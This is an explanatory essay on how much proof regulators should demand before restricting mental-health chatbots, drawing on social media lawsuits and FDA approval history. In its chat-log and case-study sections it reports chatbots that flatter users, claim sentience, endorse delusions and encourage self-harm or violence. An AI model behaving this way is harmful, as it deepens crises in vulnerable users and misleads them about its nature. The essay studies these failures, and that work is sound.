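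Two trials from 2026 compared therapy chatbots with ChatGPT, the alternative many people would use. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults recruited online to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety. But the final sample was 147, or roughly 49 per group, and a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects larger than about half a standard deviation. It could easily have missed effects as large as those in the pooled studies.

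Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, found that their counseling chatbot reduced depression and anxiety over 28 days more than ChatGPT, educational material or a waiting list did. If other researchers replicate this, it will be harder to defend general-purpose chatbots with evidence from therapy chatbots.

### Delusions in health records and chat logs

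Psychiatrists in Denmark looked for harm from chatbots by searching the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

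Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not give the risk of using a chatbot, because many of those patients may never have used one and the count leaves out any harm that staff did not record. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, believes the study found only the "tip of the iceberg". Mentions of chatbots in the records rose over time, partly because staff had become more aware of them. The researchers emphasize that they have not shown a direct causal link. Østergaard nevertheless favors what amounts to a precautionary standard. He thinks the evidence is strong enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and to stop leaving companies to judge the safety of their own products.

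*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users whose experience with chatbots they or their families considered harmful. The researchers used a language model to label each message, and its labels matched those of human readers 78% of the time in a test sample. By this method, 15.5% of user messages showed delusional thinking, 21.2% of chatbot messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, and more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic.

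The researchers manually checked the 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. It also sometimes encouraged users' violent thoughts, though the paper gives two different rates for this, 17% and 33%.

These logs show that chatbots have endorsed delusions and given dangerous responses to people in crisis. They do not show how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study also had no comparison group of users who came to no harm. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots flatter ordinary users too, so a high rate of sycophancy in 19 harmful cases does not show what set those cases apart. Conversations also ran more than twice as long after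 a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have written them and also talked for longer.

Reviews of published cases have similar limits. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin analyzed 20 media reports for a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, according to *First major study on 'AI psychosis' suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*. Morrin concluded that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking, though possibly only in people who are already vulnerable. Journalists choose striking cases and seldom have a full medical history. Doctors know more about their patients but may still find no single cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered chatbot use one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

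"AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that the reports so far can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### How many users may be in distress

Regulators also need to know how many people are exposed to these risks, and OpenAI is one of the few organizations able to estimate this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that these shares represent 560,000, 1.2 million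 and 1.2 million people, respectively. The three numbers can't be added together because one person may show more than one sign.

OpenAI warns that small errors in measuring something so rare matter a great deal. Suppose that 7 in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 6 of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. It will flag about 16 people in every 10,000, 10 of them by mistake. A change in the detector could therefore affect the estimate more than a change in users' health.

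Even perfectly accurate figures would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because many of these users would have been ill or suicidal without it, and talking to it may have helped some of them. But the estimates do give regulators a reason to care about how well ChatGPT responds, whatever caused the distress, since a small error rate across a million conversations about suicide would affect many people.

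### Why cause is hard to establish

Because people who are already unwell seek out chatbots, a harmless chatbot can look dangerous. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use correlates with mental health symptoms. Suppose 10% of adults are severely distressed, and 20% of those adults and 5% of everyone else use a chatbot for comfort. About 31% of users will then be severely distressed, compared with 9% of non-users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Researchers can adjust for distress they measured at the start, but not for a later bereavement or illness they didn't record.

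Bias can also hide harm. If the Character.AI users who became most unwell were the least likely to answer a survey a year later, the results would make users seem healthier than they were.

Case reports don't show how many similar people used a chatbot without becoming ill. Suppose 1 in 5,000 people develops psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 160,000 people a year, many of whom would probably have discussed their beliefs with it. Reporters could find hundreds of disturbing transcripts even if ChatGPT had caused none of the illnesses. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, it would cause 16,000 extra cases a year, which would be very hard to distinguish from the rest.

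Randomized trials avoid these problems but have so far been too small to find rare harms. A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people would appear about once in a trial the size of the OpenAI and MIT one. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would also struggle to justify giving people prone to psychosis a chatbot that might make them worse.

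How to interpret a study's results also depends on what it measured. A change of 0.03 points on a loneliness questionnaire is not a clinical injury, and a doctor might not notice it. Feeling better is not always a good sign. Someone with grandiose delusions may enjoy every conversation, and a person can feel less lonely while seeing less of other people, as participants in the four-week trial did on average.

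Results also go out of date. The four-week trial and the British advice trial both used GPT-4o, as did about 81% of the chats in the delusion logs whose model was known. By October 2025 OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, and estimated that its latest update had cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. But OpenAI judged the responses against its own guidelines and did not measure whether users' health improved. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in conversations with GPT-5, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

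Finally, an average can hide harm to a minority. If 90 of 100 users improve by one point on a wellbeing scale and the other ten decline by six, the average still rises by 0.3. The British trial could find no lasting difference on average even if the conversation helped some participants and hurt others. Participants in therapy trials are often seeking treatment, whereas the users at greatest risk from a companion chatbot may be people who would never enroll. The average participant was about 40 in the four-week trial and 38 in the sycophancy experiments, so neither is good evidence about teenagers.

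### What is shown, suggested and unknown

The table applies the two standards to each finding. Unless an entry mentions the strong form, it uses the milder form of the precautionary standard, which requires only a credible reason for concern.

| Finding | Status | Evidence-of-harm standard | Precautionary standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sycophantic chatbot makes people surer they are right and less willing to make amends than a critical one does | Shown, for one conversation | Satisfied only if the law counts worse judgment as harm | Satisfied for limits on sycophancy |
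| Therapy chatbots ease depression on average over several weeks | Shown, though the size of the effect varies | No harm shown, so they stay on sale | Supports a claim of benefit, but does not meet the strong form's demand for safety |
| Chatbots have endorsed delusions and encouraged self-harm in some long conversations | Shown to happen, at an unknown rate | Not satisfied unless the law treats a dangerous response as a harm in itself | Satisfied for safeguards in a crisis |
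| Chatbots worsen delusions in vulnerable people | Suggested by records, logs and case reports | Not satisfied | Satisfied for warnings and limits for people at risk |
| Heavy use increases loneliness and emotional dependence | Suggested by correlations | Not satisfied | Satisfied for modest measures, such as reminders to take breaks |
| Long-term companion use lowers wellbeing | Suggested by one study with many dropouts | Not satisfied | Satisfied for mild limits and a duty to study the question |
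| How often chatbots cause serious harm, what years of use do, and how children fare | Unknown | Not satisfied, so chatbots stay on sale | Under the strong form, the maker has not shown safety and the chatbot stays off the market |

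## What the social media debate shows about waiting for proof

For about two decades, most governments applied an evidence-of-harm standard to social media. Companies such as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could launch platforms without showing that they were safe for teenagers, and critics had to show harm afterwards. American critics struggled to get their evidence before a jury because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. By the time juries found against Meta in March 2026, researchers had published hundreds of studies of social media and teenage mental health but still disagreed about whether social media harms teenagers. They disagreed partly over the studies and partly over how much proof to demand and from whom.

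### One body of research and two standards of proof

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argues that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenage girls since about 2012. In 2023 four critics replied that the evidence was too weak, though none called social media harmless. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, a post in his newsletter, After Babel, Haidt answered that the critics were demanding the standard of proof of a criminal trial, when parents and legislators should apply the lower standard of a civil trial.

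This is a dispute about inductive risk. Haidt considers missing a real threat to children at least as bad as raising a false alarm, which implies that a 50% chance of harm, or perhaps less, is enough to justify restricting social media. He also offers a version of Pascal's wager. He thinks that if legislators follow his advice and he is wrong, the harm will be small and reversible, but if they ignore it and he is right, the harm will be larger and harder to undo.

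One of the critics, Aaron Brown, said he would not trust any field in which the odds of depression among heavy users were less than three times those among non-users. Brown also wanted social media use to explain at least 10% of the variation in depression, and most studies put it at 1% or 2%. Haidt pointed out that girls who spent more than four hours a day on social media had two to three times the depression rate of girls who spent an hour or less. The same data can show both a doubled rate and a small share of variation explained. Suppose 200 of 1,000 girls are heavy users, and 40 of them are depressed, compared with 80 of the other 800. Heavy users have twice the rate of depression, but the correlation is only about 0.12, and heavy use explains about 1.5% of the variation.

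Researchers also got different numbers because they grouped activities and teenagers differently. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that the link between digital media and teenagers' wellbeing was about as weak as the link between wellbeing and eating potatoes. Haidt objected that they had combined social media with activities such as watching films, and girls with boys. For social media alone, he put the correlation between 0.15 and 0.20, and higher for girls.

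Neither figure shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, argued that researchers had looked for large effects and found mostly small or mixed associations. She added that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more or differently. Studies of chatbot users face the same difficulty in separating cause from effect.

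Haidt is right that legislators do not have to adopt a scientific journal's standard of proof. But a lower standard does not answer Odgers, because if depression leads girls to spend more time on Instagram, the correlation will appear in study after study even if Instagram harms nobody. Haidt also likens the criminal standard to the convention that a result is significant when p is below 0.05. That convention limits only false alarms due to chance. Meeting it does not make harm 95% probable, and a significant result from a badly confounded study may leave harm less likely than not. A skeptic could therefore accept the civil standard and still side with the companies.

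### The opposed chapters of the World Happiness Report

The *World Happiness Report 2026*, an annual report on wellbeing around the world, printed both sides of the social media debate in neighboring chapters. In *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough to cause changes*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) ask whether social media is reasonably safe for a child to use and whether it has worsened the health of whole populations. They present their case as if to a civil jury. Their evidence includes surveys of young people and the adults around them, internal company documents, and four types of academic study.

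Some of the evidence about safety hardly depends on the dispute over depression. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026), a summary of the chapter, cites an internal Instagram survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the previous week. Because the reports are about events on Instagram itself, a randomized trial isn't needed to establish where the advances happened. A regulator could reasonably require Instagram to prevent such advances while researchers still argue about depression.

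On depression, Haidt and Rausch rely most heavily on experiments. They cite a pooled analysis of 32 trials in which people who cut down on social media became less depressed and anxious than people who carried on as usual. Random assignment deals with Odgers's objection, but participants knew they were cutting down and may have expected to feel better. Most of the trials lasted only a week or two, and most involved young adults. Haidt and Rausch also compare regions that got fast internet earlier with regions that got it later, and find that young people's mental health worsened as fast internet spread. Those comparisons cover whole populations over years, but fast internet also brought games, films and much else.

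*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) examines how three American bodies reached different conclusions about social media within 18 months. The US Surgeon General's office called for tighter limits on children's access. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, cautioned against strict age limits. The American Psychological Association (APA) judged social media neither inherently beneficial nor harmful and recommended changes to its design.

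The three bodies had cited 617 different academic articles, only four of which appeared in all three reports. Of the 355 articles that were mainly about social media, only 59 (about 17%) used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski conclude that the bodies differed less in the type of research they chose than in how they presented it. In one case, the APA supported a claim about the risks of endless scrolling with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that did not examine social media.

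The two chapters conflict less than they seem to. Haidt and Rausch can be right that Instagram is unsafe for some children even if most published research cannot show what it does to teenagers in general. The chapters disagree more sharply about the risks of acting. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski note experts' warnings that strict age limits could hurt young people who benefit from online contact without addressing the real sources of harm. If those experts are right, Haidt's wager is less one-sided than he suggests.

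A small average effect could also matter if it is real. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) relays an argument that an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, which many scholars would consider trivial, could do substantial harm across millions of users. If 10% of teenagers had severe symptoms of depression and social media made every teenager's symptoms worse by that amount, the share with severe symptoms would rise to about 11.7%, or 17 more teenagers in every 1,000. But a bias of the same size in a survey could make such an effect appear where none exists.

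### From no proof of harm to no proof of safety

In a May 2023 advisory, the Surgeon General concluded that there was not enough evidence to consider social media sufficiently safe for young people, and described children as "unknowing participants in a decades-long experiment". The National Academies found that research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Both statements can be true, because inconclusive research proves neither harm nor safety. The two bodies assigned the burden of proof differently, with the Surgeon General looking for evidence of safety and the National Academies for evidence of harm, so more studies of the same quality would not have resolved their disagreement.

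The advisory had no legal force, so Meta did not have to prove anything in response. According to Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*, Ravi Iyer, a psychologist at the University of Southern California who once worked at Meta, told a UK parliamentary committee on 24 June 2026 that the law should put the burden of proof on companies. It would presume a platform unsafe for under-16s if it combined certain design features, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and feeds that maximize engagement, unless the company showed that its platform did not have those features. Iyer compared this to a food manufacturer showing that its product contains nothing known to cause cancer.

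Under this rule, a company would not have to run a ten-year study of teenagers' health. An inspector could check within days whether a platform has autoplay, so the company would know what to prove and could not prolong the argument. But someone must first decide which features belong on the list, and the APA's mistaken citation shows how easily an expert body can treat a plausible suspicion as an established finding. A platform with none of the listed features could also be harmful.

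A legislature might list long-term memory and unprompted morning messages as risky features of the companion app Fern. Fern's maker could then satisfy the law by removing both, even if the real danger was Fern's tendency to agree with its users.

### How the lack of proof sustains itself

Orben, who had co-written the study that compared digital media with potatoes, later argued that governments should stop waiting for conclusive evidence. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) blame the delay on a cycle that the University of Cambridge sets out in its account of the paper:

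1. Technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave the work to independent scientists, who lack money and access to company data.
2. Those scientists cannot produce strong evidence about cause in time to inform a decision.
3. Governments struggle to justify regulation without such evidence, and companies cite its absence when they resist new rules.
4. Companies that escape regulation have even less reason to pay for safety research, so the cycle continues.

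In 2020, according to After Babel, Meta ran an internal experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook or Instagram for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. One of its researchers warned that keeping such results secret would resemble what tobacco companies did. A week-long experiment would not have settled the debate, but if Meta had published it, independent scientists could have checked the result and tried to repeat it years earlier.

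Orben and Matias propose to break the cycle with "minimum viable evidence". Designers and scientists often need evidence that a technology causes harm before they may test a remedy. Orben and Matias would let them test remedies while still gathering that evidence. Panels of experts, affected communities or members of the public would decide how much evidence is enough to begin. The threshold would be lower for a company's product if the company obstructed independent research and was not open about its own safety tests. Public registries of reported harms would help researchers decide where to look.

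A lower threshold produces more false alarms. Suppose researchers study 100 chatbot features, of which 20 are harmful, and each study is as weak as the university's study of 800 people in Fern's case. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would flag about three harmful features and four harmless ones. With a rate of 20%, they would flag about nine harmful features and 16 harmless ones. Most of those alarms would be false, but researchers would also find nearly three times as many harmful features.

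Whether that is a good exchange depends on what happens after an alarm. Orben and Matias want researchers to respond by testing a remedy, so a false alarm may result in little more than an unnecessary trial. If a government banned every flagged feature, it would remove 16 harmless ones. Tests can also hurt people, for instance by switching off a chatbot's memory for someone who relies on it.

The lower threshold for obstructive companies needs a separate defense, because secrecy does not make a product more dangerous. One reason is that a company with reassuring results would usually want to publish them, so silence is weak evidence that the results are bad. A better reason is that companies could no longer gain by withholding data. The panel would still have to distinguish obstruction from a legitimate refusal, such as one that protects users' privacy.

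### What a jury decided and what Meta agreed to

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) lists the questions the jurors answered about YouTube. They agreed that the company was negligent in designing or operating the platform and failed to adequately warn of its dangers, and that each failure was a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. Under California law, a substantial factor does not have to be the only cause.

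Ten of the twelve jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question (Good Morning America, 2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and $3 million in punitive damages. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied a new trial. She ruled that Section 230 did not protect the companies' design choices and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content (The American Bazaar, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta has appealed, ABC News reported in July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

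The jurors were judging what had happened to one person, so their verdict does not settle the scientific question. Instagram could have contributed substantially to K.G.M.'s illness and still have little effect on the average teenager. A verdict for Meta would not have shown that Instagram is safe for others either.

Later cases have added little. A Florida teenager dropped his suit against Meta days before trial in July (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). In October Meta settled with another teenager in the middle of a trial (Claims Journal, 2026, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*), so no jury weighed the evidence in either case.

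Meta reached its largest settlement on 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial of claims by state attorneys general. It agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). For users under 18, Meta will set a default limit of two hours a day and block use between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. It will also stop showing teenagers like counts, and an independent auditor will check that it complies. The settlement covers 48 states, Newsday reported. It leaves out New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general considered the terms too weak. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

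A judge approved the agreement the same day, but neither she nor a jury decided whether Instagram had harmed teenagers' mental health. The states had also accused Meta of misleading the public and of illegally collecting young children's data, so the size of the payment does not measure psychological harm.

The new limits could still produce useful evidence. If Meta introduced them at different times in randomly chosen states, researchers could compare teenagers who had the limits with teenagers who did not yet have them. If Meta introduces all the limits in every state at once, researchers will find it hard to tell which of them helped, or whether any did. The terms California announced provide for an audit of compliance but do not mention a study of teenagers' health.

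### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The history of social media shows how slowly evidence can accumulate when companies have no duty to supply it, though it is not evidence that chatbots are harmful. Whether the same delay is likely with chatbots depends on how the two products differ.

Social media connects people, which makes its effects hard to isolate. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) cites a Facebook experiment in which messages about voting produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw them and another 280,000 among their friends. A trial that compared only individuals would have missed most of the effect. A teenager who quits Instagram may also feel worse simply because everyone else is still on it. A chatbot conversation usually involves one person, so a trial can compare users with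 non-users more cleanly. Some effects could still spread, for example if teenagers who confide in chatbots become less available to their friends.

Chatbot makers also have more control over their content than social media companies do. Other users create most of what a teenager sees on Instagram, and Meta decides how to display it, whereas a chatbot's replies come from its maker's own model. The maker can test that model before launch and change it afterwards, so it has less excuse for not knowing how its product responds to a person in crisis. Who produces the content also matters in lawsuits against chatbot makers.

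Records of use are also better for chatbots. Haidt complains that researchers have to ask teenagers to guess how many hours they spend on social media, while only the platforms know what the teenagers saw. A chatbot's logs can contain both sides of every conversation, though not what happened to the user later. The logs may be far more intimate than a record of videos watched, so a maker could have good reasons not to hand them over. A rule that penalizes obstruction would have to offer a safe alternative, such as letting approved researchers analyze the logs on the company's own computers.

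Rapid change makes the problem worse for chatbots. Matias says technology products already change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, and a new model can change every reply. Chatbot researchers can at least avoid one weakness of the earlier work. About 82% of the social media articles that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined covered social media or screen time without specifying a platform. A study of "AI use" that does not identify the chatbot and its version would be just as hard to apply. In *From social media to artificial intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to correct such failings before a wave of similar studies on AI and children arrives.

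Time also affects which studies are possible. Social media is now so common that researchers can hardly find a representative group of non-users, so they often ask users to stop for a while. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain why this can mislead by imagining a study of the language-learning app Duolingo. Long-time users who stopped for a week would forget very little, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Similarly, years of social media use could cause harm that a week's break does not undo.

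Researchers can still find many people who have never used a chatbot for comfort, and randomly offer some of them access. That will become harder as use spreads, and RAND's surveys suggest it is spreading quickly among young Americans.

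## How drugs and medical devices must be proved before sale

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has accepted its evidence that the drug is safe and works. Social media companies never had this burden. The requirement, called pre-market approval, is the best-known example of strong precaution. Congress created it in two steps, each after a disaster.

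### From Elixir Sulfanilamide to thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's flavor, appearance and smell, but no law required it to test for toxicity, and it didn't. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the name was misleading, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't.

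The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could then sell it without the FDA's explicit approval if the agency raised no objection within a set period, usually 60 days.

Thalidomide, a sedative, exposed the weakness of that default. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the review period each time. Meanwhile, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale and required makers to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies. From then on, a maker whose studies were inconclusive could not sell the drug.

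Requiring proof of effectiveness made sense as a response to an unsafe drug, because regulators can't judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing how the drug benefits patients. If a drug does nothing, for example, even a small risk is unacceptable.

### What a maker has to show

A drug company first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to begin human trials. These usually have three phases. The first tests safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers. The second looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. The third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company then submits the results with a proposed label stating who should take the drug, for what condition and at what dose. The FDA has traditionally expected two convincing trials, though since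 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence.

FDA reviewers then weigh benefit against risk, without a formula. They consider how serious the condition is, how well existing treatments work, how certain the benefit is, and whether a warning or monitoring could control the risks. They may accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a hay fever drug.

The requirements for a medical device depend on its risk. Most low-risk devices need no review. For most moderate-risk devices, according to slides by Bajaj, an FDA official, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. High-risk devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the "De Novo" route, which creates a precedent for later products.

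The FDA used the equivalence route to clear Rejoyn, a prescription app without generative AI, for adults with depression who are already taking an antidepressant and under a clinician's care. Its maker had compared it with a sham app in 354 patients. According to a summary by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, depression scores fell by 9.03 points with Rejoyn and 7.25 with the sham. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0568), although secondary measures met it. The FDA evidently did not treat that threshold as a strict cutoff. Patients using the sham app improved four-fifths as much as those using Rejoyn, so without a comparison group the maker could have credited Rejoyn with all nine points.

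### Antidepressants and a harm found after approval

Even a drug that passes these tests can turn out to cause psychological harm. The FDA approved Prozac and several similar antidepressants for adults in the late 1980s and 1990s. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses and age groups the FDA has not approved, and many gave these drugs to children and teenagers. When alarm about suicidal behavior grew in 2003, Prozac was the only one the FDA had approved for depression in children.

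The FDA pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The average trial had fewer than 200 patients, so it would have had about four cases with the drug and two with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

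Companies had described these events inconsistently, so the FDA had outside experts reclassify them without knowing which patients had taken the drug. That was a sensible way to handle borderline cases like those in the dioxin studies. In October 2004 the agency ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on all antidepressants. It extended the warning to young adults in 2007, and the drugs stayed on sale.

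The placebo-controlled trials could separate the drugs' effect from that of depression itself, which case reports could not do. Many of the trials were run because a 1997 law rewarded companies with six more months of market exclusivity for studying their drugs in children. Makers of companion chatbots have had no comparable reason to run trials, so regulators have no similar trial data to search when they suspect harm.

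The benefits of antidepressants also need weighing. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues (2007) pooled trials in young people and found that, among those with depression, 61% improved on an antidepressant and 50% on a placebo. About 3% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on a placebo had suicidal thoughts or attempts. At those rates, treating 1,000 depressed young people would help about 110 who would not have improved on a placebo, and cause suicidal thoughts or attempts in about 10.

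Researchers still disagree about whether the warning did more harm than good. Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) found that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by nearly a third relative to its earlier trend, while an indirect measure of suicide attempts rose by about 22%. Deaths by suicide did not change. Critics replied that the measure was a poor guide to actual attempts, and that other data showed no such rise. In a 2024 review of the strongest studies, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded that the warnings had reduced care and increased suicide attempts and deaths. These studies compare trends before and after the warning, so another change at about the same time could explain part of the result.

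The dispute matters for chatbots because a warning that seems low-risk can lead to deaths if it frightens people away from help they need. Researchers may still be arguing about its effects 20 years later.

### Why most chatbots need no approval

Fern's maker could sell its companion app without any of this evidence. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives the legal definition of a medical device as a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. The law excludes software that is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products without FDA review, and the agency acknowledges that users may not know the difference between these apps and reviewed devices.

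Fern is a device if its maker advertises it as a treatment for depression, but probably not if the maker advertises the same software as someone to talk to after a long day. FDA regulations allow officials to infer intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, so a disclaimer does not always keep a product from counting as a device. But the rule still gives makers a reason to claim less. A company with good evidence that its chatbot relieves depression needs authorization before it can say so, while a company with no evidence can sell its chatbot as a friend without authorization.

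Researchers in Dresden argue that regulators should treat a chatbot offering therapy-like guidance as a medical device, whatever its maker calls it (TU Dresden, *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, 2025). Some chatbots have posed as licensed clinicians. Under the researchers' proposal, Fern would need approval if it guided a user through treatment for panic attacks, but not if it only chatted about the user's day.

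This argument is strong when a maker designs a chatbot to act as a therapist. It is harder to apply to ChatGPT, which a user can turn into a makeshift therapist with a simple instruction. The researchers propose that general-purpose chatbots state that they are not approved for mental health care, give only basic non-medical information and direct users to professional help. Someone who cannot get a therapist could then lose a useful conversation and be referred to care they cannot get.

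### The FDA's position on generative AI

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about mental health devices that use generative AI. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health. It had authorized fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. The committee considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

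According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), committee members thought such a device could bring therapy to people who lack it, but might miss cues that a human therapist would notice. They doubted that a waiting list was an ideal comparison, and the Therabot trial has this weakness. They were more comfortable with using the device for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. For a version that diagnosed and treated people without a clinician, they wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children, they called for a device designed for each age group and large trials led by specialists.

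The FDA (2026) followed on August 18 with a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Explaining what panic attacks are would rank low on both criteria, while telling a patient to stop taking an antidepressant would rank higher on both.

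Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several details that matter for emotional use. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive. Patient-facing software may be rated riskier because patients can't easily spot mistakes. Reviewers would examine whole conversations, since one that begins with information can drift into advice. They would count it as a failure if a chatbot missed an emergency or sent everyone to the emergency room.

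Under the proposal, a maker would first run its finished product through standardized tests, including long conversations and attempts to manipulate it. The maker would then check the results in more realistic conditions, such as role-play with actors or, for some devices, a randomized trial. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would benefit, strongly favors this trade. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

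This trade moves risk from trial volunteers to ordinary patients, so it is defensible only if the maker looks hard for harm and the FDA is prepared to withdraw a device when the maker does not provide the promised evidence.

The ideas in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not binding. The paper says that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper also leaves open which software counts as a device. For Fern and ChatGPT, that question matters most. The comment period closed on October 19. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health care providers and device companies had submitted hundreds of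 comments.

The FDA lets a few devices reach patients before authorization. Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected makers can supply products for certain conditions, including depression and anxiety, through a Medicare payment program. A clinician must supervise treatment, and the device must not pose a potentially serious risk. Makers collect data on how patients fare and should eventually apply for authorization. The agency acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot.

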